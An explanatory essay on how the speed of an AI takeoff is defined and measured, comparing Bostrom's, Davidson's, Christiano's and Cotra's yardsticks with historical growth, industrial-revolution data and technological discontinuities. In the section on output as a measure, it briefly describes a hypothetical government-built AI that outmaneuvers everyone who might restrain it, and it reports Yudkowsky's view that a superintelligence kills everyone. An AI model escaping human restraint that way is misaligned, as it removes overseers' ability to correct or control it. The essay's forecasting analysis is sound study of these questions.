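# How fast AI could transform society, and how the pace of change is measured

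## What makes a change transformative, and what makes it abrupt or gradual?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes how people live and produce about as much as farming or industry did. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations. Researchers disagree about how long a third change of that size would last, and the durations in the literature range from minutes to many decades. Some of that range reflects disagreement about technology and economies, but a good part of it comes from different uses of the usual terms, "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue, lists about a dozen meanings for these and related terms.

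A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated level of ability or effect to a much higher one. Takeoff speed is the length of that period. Common markers are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task as well as a human professional, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that.

### Transformation as an effect

Most definitions of transformative AI specify an effect on the world but not the kind of machine that produces it, so a system could qualify without matching human thought. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes a growing consensus in policy circles that AI short of human level could still have a transformative impact.

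*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Allan Dafoe's requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Zhang and Dafoe's requires long-term impacts as profound as the industrial revolution's. Michael Horowitz's covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task without reaching superintelligence, so it includes much AI whose effects would not be comparable to the steam engine's. All four are vague, and none specifies how to check whether the change has happened.

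*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets out nine problems for economists, from growth to the distribution of income. As Wladawsky-Berger reports it, the paper's threshold for transformative AI is growth in total-factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) at least three to five times as fast as the historical average. If that average is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent, which would double output from the same inputs every 14 to 23 years.

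Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, once proposed a much higher threshold: software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, provided that people use it wherever it would be profitable. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, treats this as the standard definition at the time. If growth is about 3 percent a year, ten times as fast means 30 percent, and output then doubles in about two years and eight months. The two thresholds for "transformative" therefore differ by a factor of five to nine in doubling time. Software could meet Cotra's threshold even if nobody used it, because the threshold concerns what would happen if people did.

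### Two end points and a quantity

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the speed of an AI takeoff by how long, in ordinary clock time, the most capable machine's intellectual ability takes to rise from roughly human-level general intelligence to strong superintelligence. He defines strong superintelligence as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, says a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These bands reflect what people could do in the time available. Governments could react and engineers could test each system before building a stronger one if the takeoff lasted decades, but not if it lasted an afternoon.

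The start and end points used to measure takeoff are both imprecise. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept and described powerful AI as a continuum with no discrete point on it. On a continuum, the earlier someone places "human level", the longer the takeoff they measure from the same history. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this already distorts forecasts, because people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version in mind, which exaggerates the gap they predict between AGI and radical superintelligence.

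Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the distance in work instead. The clock starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops when AI could readily automate 100 percent. Each term has a condition attached:

- A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's reading of what the eyes take in counts; the turning of the wrench does not.
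- *Readily* means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and workflow, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority.
- *Automate* is stronger than *perform*. There must be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task.

Davidson concedes that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could reach a 5 percent threshold, and by 50 percent the effects might already be transformative. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labor, so 20 percent of that labor is worth about $10 trillion a year. The report says the measure is limited because nobody has a good way to observe what share of tasks AI can do, and because the set of tasks changes as new kinds of work appear.

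Estimates of how long takeoff lasts depend on the chosen start and end points, even within a single model. Davidson ran a simulation many times with varied assumptions, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI research and development. The research takeoff is longer because it probably starts sooner, since AI research is easier to automate than most work. Davidson's best guess for the interval from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year.

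### Ability and impact

Davidson's definition concerns only what AI *could* do. A company that could hand over a fifth of its office work to AI within a year may take ten years to do so, or never start. Davidson therefore separates capability takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in what it actually changes. The Open Philanthropy report considers measuring impact by the years economic growth takes to go from 5 percent to 30 percent a year, which would be easy to read from the statistics. Davidson preferred the task measure because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit a whole process, hold back any effect on output.

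Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a very fast takeoff, gives an example of such a bottleneck in a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time before anyone receives it. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would be much better at vaccine design, but patients would get the vaccine hardly any sooner. Years of accumulated ability can also take effect all at once if a regulator lifts a ban, or if the cost of running a system falls below the wage of the person it would replace.

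### Steep growth without a jump

People often hear "fast" as "with a sudden jump". These are separate properties, and a little mathematics helps to keep them apart.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every ten years is eight times its starting size after thirty. Its rate of increase is proportional to its size, so dx/dt = x/k for some constant k. In hyperbolic growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the *square* of the size. The solution is x = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. The quantity doubles whenever the time remaining until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the next ones take 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the infinite series of doublings takes 32 years in total. David Roodman's model of world output over ten thousand years follows this pattern, and Kokotajlo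 notes that its median run reaches infinity in 2047. No real economy can reach infinite output, so a hyperbola can at best describe economic growth for a limited time.

A discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace's definition, which measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a quantity had been doubling every two years and one invention multiplies it by 32, that is five doublings at once, or a ten-year discontinuity. The result depends on which trend one extends. A straight line drawn through the eighteenth century would have missed most nineteenth-century growth, so the industrial revolution looks like a break from that line, though it may fit a hyperbolic trend.

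A continuous change can still be over within a year. In the simulation for Open Philanthropy, abilities are assumed to improve continuously with research effort, yet in a tenth of the runs the share of tasks AI can do rises from 20 percent to 100 percent in 0.8 years or less. A jump, on the other hand, can have little effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, broke the earlier trend in Go performance but had no visible effect on the world economy.

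"Slow" has also had a meaning that has little to do with time. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI could make the world economy double within months. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* classifies this as a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because Hanson expects progress to be spread over many projects and thinks it unlikely that one of them will outpace the rest of the world.

### Christiano's doubling test

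Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. In a slow takeoff, the same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses a third label, "no takeoff", for the possibility that output never doubles within a year.

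To see how the test works, suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output multiplies by a constant factor g each year. Total output is the sum of the two. For the total to double within a year, the growth in AI output, (g − 1) times its current size, has to equal current total output. That first happens when AI output reaches 1/(g − 2). The last step is to look back four years from that moment.

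| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Total output then | Total four years earlier | Growth over the four years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.98-fold | fast, narrowly |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.00 | 1.12-fold | fast |

If AI output triples each year while human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output also reaches 1, and it takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is 1/81 and the total is 1.01. The total therefore grows 1.98-fold over those four years, just short of the doubling that would have made the takeoff slow. If AI output grows 2.5-fold each year, the four-year doubling is complete well before the one-year doubling begins. If it grows tenfold each year, the economy looks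 almost ordinary until the year in which it doubles.

A small change in the assumptions can change the classification. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year while AI output keeps tripling, total output grows 2.19-fold over the preceding four years, so the change now counts as slow. The example also treats human and AI work as interchangeable. If each makes the other more productive, AI raises total output earlier, and the four-year doubling is more likely to come first.

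A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is still fast, since a four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year. For comparison, output in the "extreme change" scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is 32 percent higher by 2030, which is already well beyond the usual economic estimates. A takeoff that went from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling within a few years would be moderate in Bostrom's bands. Hyperbolic growth also counts as slow by Christiano's definition. On the curve C/(T − t), the first one-year doubling starts two years before T, and output has already tripled over the four years before that.

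AI Impacts, a research group, applied a scaled version of the test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years. It found one such time between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this standard, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff.

### Years of progress per year

Cotra prefers to measure the speed of progress in physical technology, a yardstick that lies between ability and output. The baseline is the average pace over the past 20 years or so at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. That pace counts as one year of progress per year. If AI could do all the intellectual work of those scientists in 2028, the yardstick would be how many years of progress, at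 the old human pace, the fields then made in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly advances during that time, but then it advances abruptly, and inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. A century of progress in one month is a pace of 1,200 years of progress per year.

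In the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the feedback loop is complete only when machines have taken over the whole chain of physical production behind AI. The acceleration is therefore more gradual, and its effects become visible in the physical world before a fully automated scientist exists. Even in this view, the world becomes unrecognizable within years.

On the no-takeoff view, automating science speeds up research only modestly, or just keeps it from slowing down, and the figure stays near one. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI endangers human survival hold this view, often while expecting AGI within a few years. They can agree with people who are worried about AI on when AGI will arrive, but disagree on nearly everything that would happen afterward. For example, the first country to gain a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on the others if that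 lead put its weapons centuries ahead, but not if it put them only seven months ahead.

Comparing the pace of change with the past is hard in practice, especially for new technologies. One can plot the energy batteries store per kilogram and see how much it used to improve in a year. But a technology that has never existed has no past pace to compare against, so saying it "would have taken centuries" is a guess. Averaging across fields that improve in different units takes even more judgment.

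| Definition | Start | End | Quantity | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | human-level machine | strong superintelligence | ability of the best system | minutes to days |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | share of tasks, by 2020 value | no cutoff; the answer is a number of years |
| Christiano | a four-year doubling | the first one-year doubling | world output | no complete four-year doubling comes first |
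| Cotra | AI does all of scientists' intellectual work | none; the measure is a rate | progress in physical technology | centuries of progress within months or less |

### Whether output comes too late

Christiano chose world output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. The main objection is that the decisive events may be over before growth in output speeds up. Kokotajlo frames this objection around a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return each follow some set of AI abilities after some delay, and nobody has shown that the sets or the delays match.

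AI might shift political power before it speeds up economic growth. Speeding up the world economy means replacing a great deal of human work, which requires AI to be cheaper than people. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still give a political faction its power. Wars can also bring change faster than markets do; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a larger precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up markedly only around 1850.

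The essay also has two stories in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In the first, useful AI products exist for years and everyone can see what is coming, but adoption lags so far behind that growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30. The test result is "fast" despite the ample warning. In the second, a government pools the country's computing centers and abruptly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmaneuvers everyone who might restrain it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test result is "slow".

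In his published debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky mainly expects economic growth to stay around 5 percent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone. He agrees that every powerful system will have had a slightly weaker precursor, but denies that we can infer much from this about the systems' effects. For example, the first nuclear reactor was already almost critical an hour before it went critical. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, but they have had far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the planet.

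Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument that engineers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that the qualities engineers work on directly tend to improve steadily. On the point about delay, he told Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but kept his position.

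Historical examples give neither side strong support. Commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed to research that favors the objection, on how technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can lower output at first while businesses pay to reorganize around them. But Kokotajlo conceded to a commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy that the industrial revolution supports part of the argument less than he had thought. The conquests before 1700 relied on both ships and guns, so they are at most an analogy for a case in which one technology drives both the power and the growth.

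Another problem with output as a measure is that it can hide large differences in what AI achieves. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes cheaper and half on goods whose prices it doesn't affect, and keep buying the two in the same relative quantities. If the price of the first group falls to a tenth of its old level, the same money buys 1.8 times as much overall. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, the same money buys 2.0 times as much, so a further thousandfold fall in price adds only about a tenth to output.

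Output is a fair measure of whether production and living standards have changed, which is most of what "transformative" means, but it gives poor warning of who will be in control by the time they have. For that purpose, Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about the risks, progress spread over many projects, and a world already visibly strange. He accepts that these conditions lack precise criteria, but thinks it better to sharpen them than to keep an exact definition of the wrong thing.

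## How quickly did earlier transformations arrive?

The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which set the standard for "transformative" change, were both slow. Farming took about 2,500 years to replace hunting and gathering as the main source of economic growth, and most economic historians now think that British growth rose gradually during the industrial revolution. Growth rates have still risen enormously over ten thousand years. Researchers disagree about whether they rose in steps or along a single accelerating curve, and the two views suggest different things about a third transformation.

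### From hunting to farming

No one recorded world output in 5000 BC, so researchers estimate it from rough population figures, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. From such estimates, Hanson calculated in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that world output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers (0.0003 percent growth a year) and about every 909 years among farmers (0.08 percent a year).

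On these estimates, farming overtook hunting as a share of world output around 4900 BC. Farming populations had by then grown exponentially for several millennia, but they started as such a small part of humanity that the world total hardly moved. The date also averages over separate events, since radiocarbon studies that Ben Garfinkel collected for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggest that growth accelerated separately in different regions.

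### Britain: a break or a slow rise?

The British figures are far better, though historians have argued over them for decades. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole were the first to apply national accounting to the period. They estimated that growth accelerated from the 1780s until, in the early nineteenth century, total output was growing by about 3 percent a year and industrial output by about 4 percent, both unprecedented rates.

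In the early 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised such estimates of growth sharply downward, which implied that more of the growth had happened earlier. For example, if we know average income in 1860 and cut our estimate of growth over the preceding 80 years from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, our estimate of income in 1780 rises by about half. The estimates depend heavily on how much weight each sector gets, because national growth is a weighted average of growth across sectors. Cotton grew very fast but was a small sector. Crafts thought it might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing.

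Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, reply to the gradualists partly by questioning their data. The gradualists' estimates rely on occupational tables drawn largely from burial records, which seldom give the jobs of women and children, although both were a growing part of the manufacturing workforce. Peter Lindert, who helped compile the tables, warned that the numbers for industry, agriculture and commerce could be wrong by as much as 60 percent. Crafts's sample of industries leaves out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others, and small new firms left few records. Berg and Hudson expect these gaps to bias measured growth downward.

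Berg and Hudson also argue that even perfect data on growth can be a poor guide to transformation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr had pointed out that papermaking moved into mechanized factories but grew slowly, while construction and coal mining grew at a respectable rate with manual methods. Crafts had compared industrial production in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in trend growth only in Britain and Hungary, although Germany and Russia plainly industrialized too. Berg and Hudson conclude that either the estimates are too poor for the purpose or the trend rate of growth is a bad guide to whether an economy is changing fundamentally.

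Later work with quite different data mostly supports the gradualists on timing. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid sector weights and infer productivity from wages and population, two of the best-measured series over so long a span. With a fixed amount of land, more workers means a lower wage:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The coefficient α measures how strongly crowding depresses wages. The Black Death provides one way to estimate α, because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The economy could not have returned to that point if productivity had grown in the meantime. Wages and population did not begin to rise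 together until the seventeenth century.

| Estimate | Period | Productivity growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England | 1250–1600 | 0 | – |
| | 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 350 |
| | 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 140 |
| Crafts's 1980s figures, Britain | 1760–1801 | 0.2% | 350 |
| | 1801–1831 | 0.7% | 100 |
| | 1831–1860 | 1.0% | 70 |

There is still a visible change of pace around 1810, but its size depends on how the declining role of land is counted. Steam power meant that energy no longer had to come from the land, so land mattered less and less to output. Bouscasse and colleagues treat this as a change in the structure of the economy, not as productivity growth. When they ignore this structural change, the break in 1810 becomes much larger. A historian who sees the escape from dependence on land as the core of the industrial revolution could therefore accept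 all their data and still see a fairly sharp break.

*Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an online essay, opens by saying that the gradualists had won the debate two decades earlier. Their view has also held up as the data have improved. Crafts (2023), in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, again found that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate, with peaks in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. These findings don't refute Berg and Hudson's conceptual point that slow growth in the national average is compatible with rapid change in particular industries and regions, and many contemporaries were astonished by what they saw.

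### The spread to the rest of the world

Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong.

| Doubling ended in | Approximate years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

World economic growth peaked about two centuries after the first British cotton mills opened. Output per person in the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Japan and others grew faster while catching up, and Japan slowed once it had caught up. So part of the world's acceleration after 1860 came from more countries industrializing, and part came from population growth. Over about two hundred years, the time the world economy took to double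 fell from 200 years to 15.

### Three modes or one curve

Hanson reads this history as a sequence of exponential modes, each with a constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually dominates it. The version Hanson prefers has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
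| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The industrial doubling time looks too short because, in this model, the world is only halfway through the change. Hanson combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When *a* = 1, the two add up. When *a* is large, the economy switches abruptly to the larger one, as one would expect if the two compete for the same land and labor. An *a* near zero makes the switch gradual. The best fit has an *a* of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so Hanson calls the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smooth.

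"Sharp" and "smooth" here describe a transition's length relative to the new mode's doubling time. In the formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight on the new mode rises from 10 to 90 percent in 4.4/(*a* × *d*) years, where *d* is the difference between the two growth rates. The "sharp" change to farming takes about 2,400 years, or fewer than three farming doublings. The "smooth" change to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or nearly seventy industrial doublings.

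Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. By the same formula, a change to a 2.3-week mode would take about three years if it were as smooth as the change to industry, and about six weeks if it were as sharp as the change to farming.

Hanson's dates for the arrival of the next growth mode range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what one assumes the modes have in common. When he refitted the model to data ending in 1900, the industrial doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the midpoint of the change moved from 2020 to about 2060. Timing is the weaker part of the forecast, but he extrapolates all of it from two economic transitions and an earlier one in the evolution of brains.

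The hyperbolic reading needs no separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on the equation

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, output follows the hyperbola C/(T − t), and any B above 0 still leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling then takes 68 percent as long as the last. After a first doubling of 16 years, the whole infinite series would be over in about 50 years, compared with 32 for B = 1.

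Most earlier researchers drew such curves through the data without a proper statistical test. Roodman adds random shocks at every moment, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and calculates how probable each recorded level of output was, given the one before. In the data since 10,000 BC, output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and other versions of the data give 2041 and 2060. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a less extreme milestone, with the model giving even odds that world growth will reach 30 percent a year by 2043.

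Roodman does not expect infinite output, which physics rules out. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, output in the same kind of model exploded and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in both directions, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Whether the data can decide

Garfinkel examined the ancient data at length and has little confidence in them. As far as he could tell, the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper on accelerating growth come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, since a one-off transition fits at least as well.

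Roodman's early figures are rough. He assumes an income of $400 a person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and a database he uses for error margins gives a margin of plus or minus 75 percent for world population in AD 1. For dates before 1500 without income estimates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when average income in Europe probably rose. Roodman tested the effect of the early figures being all too high or all too low, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about a shared bias, but less so about errors that change the shape of the curve.

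Christiano, replying to Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration because it has fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials and, he thought, fits much better after 1500, where the data are good. He also suspected that people take discrete revolutions seriously mainly because of the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

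Roodman replied, in the comments on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 produces the explosion. But he conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as in 1820.

If growth comes in distinct modes, it can stay constant for a long time and then speed up a hundredfold, with little sign of the change in earlier figures, so the episodic reading is no more cautious than the hyperbolic one. A hyperbola makes further acceleration the default, while a series of modes leaves open whether there will be another. The data from before 1500 are too poor to give either reading much weight as a forecast.

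### The slowdown since about 1960

Both readings also fit recent decades poorly, even though the data are excellent. On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent, output should grow by about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year, 28 years before the date when it becomes infinite. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year. Hanson's curve implies a doubling time of about 13 years over the same period.

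The usual explanation is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Then, beyond a certain income, people stopped having more children as they grew richer. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's less technical account of his model, expects any model of early growth to fit only until conditions change. Davidson thinks the same theory covers both periods, because growth can accelerate only while extra output also produces extra researchers. If new ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population yields only steady growth, so the theory would predict the lack of acceleration since 1880.

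### Dates that have come due

People have been extrapolating accelerating progress to specific dates for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a general "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he later extended the law to human thought, and that in 1909 he predicted progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

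| Extrapolation | Quantity | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | technology and thought | 2025 or earlier | passed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | world population | 13 November 2026 | population growth slowed instead, to about 1% a year |
| Hanson's hyperbola, fitted for comparison | world output | 2004 | passed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | technology and intelligence | mid-2040s | still ahead |
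| Roodman, 2020 | world output | 2047 (median) | still ahead |

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on AI at Google, made the best-known prediction whose date has not yet passed. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that each gives way to a steeper one, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the curve alone cannot determine the date of the Singularity. Fisher and Severini report that many critics regard the argument as closer to religion than to science.

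In the late 1990s, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a desktop computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain in roughly the mid-2020s, which would make it possible for computers to replace most human labor. That date has arrived, and computers have not yet replaced most human labor.

A weakness of dates projected from hyperbolic growth is that they move later whenever growth fails to accelerate. Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2031 with data up to 2000, but 2047 with data up to 2019.

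### Jumps in single technologies

World output could hide sudden changes in particular technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such changes. Its researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have broken a trend, then found measures with historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure or the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

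The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The group recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of a hundred or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure convincing.

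The search turned up 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Ten events produced a jump that was large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
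| Paris Gun, First World War | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
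| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These sizes depend heavily on the assumed trend. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years before nuclear weapons brought a further factor of more than two thousand. That jump represents several thousand years of progress if the old trend was exponential, but three million years if it was linear. For the *Great Eastern*, the assumed trend makes the jump look small. Warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

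Grace (2020) finds in *Discontinuous progress in history* that some jumps came from steady progress crossing a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships. A missile must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the Atlantic at all, so someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

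Many famous inventions produced little or no visible jump in measures of progress. Penicillin made no visible break in American deaths from syphilis, and Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate jump. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to deliver explosive force. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words. Measures of a product's features, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures, but a transformation depends much more on cost and overall usefulness than on a record in one feature.

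About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump somewhere in their history. Each trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump per year, or 1 percent per decade, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, these frequencies are best taken as an upper bound for similar technologies. The bound is loose because the group studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

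Changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant than jumps. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 superconductor, compared with 0.41 before. A jump is some evidence that faster progress will follow, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

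### When the technology does the research

Two of the trends concerned AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current boom. Neither had a jump of ten years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the AI Impacts record as a starting estimate and concludes that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard on improvement. Progress in such a field combines many partial solutions, so a leap in one seldom changes the total much. The paper acknowledges that a large enough paradigm change could make this record irrelevant. It also predicts that progress will be smooth relative to *inputs*, so progress could still rise steeply in calendar time if inputs start growing much faster.

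People did the research behind every invention in the historical record, so the nearest precedents for AI that does research are tools and institutions that helped people share knowledge. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but AI Impacts found no clear jump. Bouscasse and colleagues name printing and literacy among the plausible causes of English productivity growth, which began about a century and a half after Gutenberg. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that specialist science distinguishes the industrial growth mode from earlier ones. In these cases, better ways of producing knowledge changed the growth rate without an obvious leap, and the economy took generations to respond.

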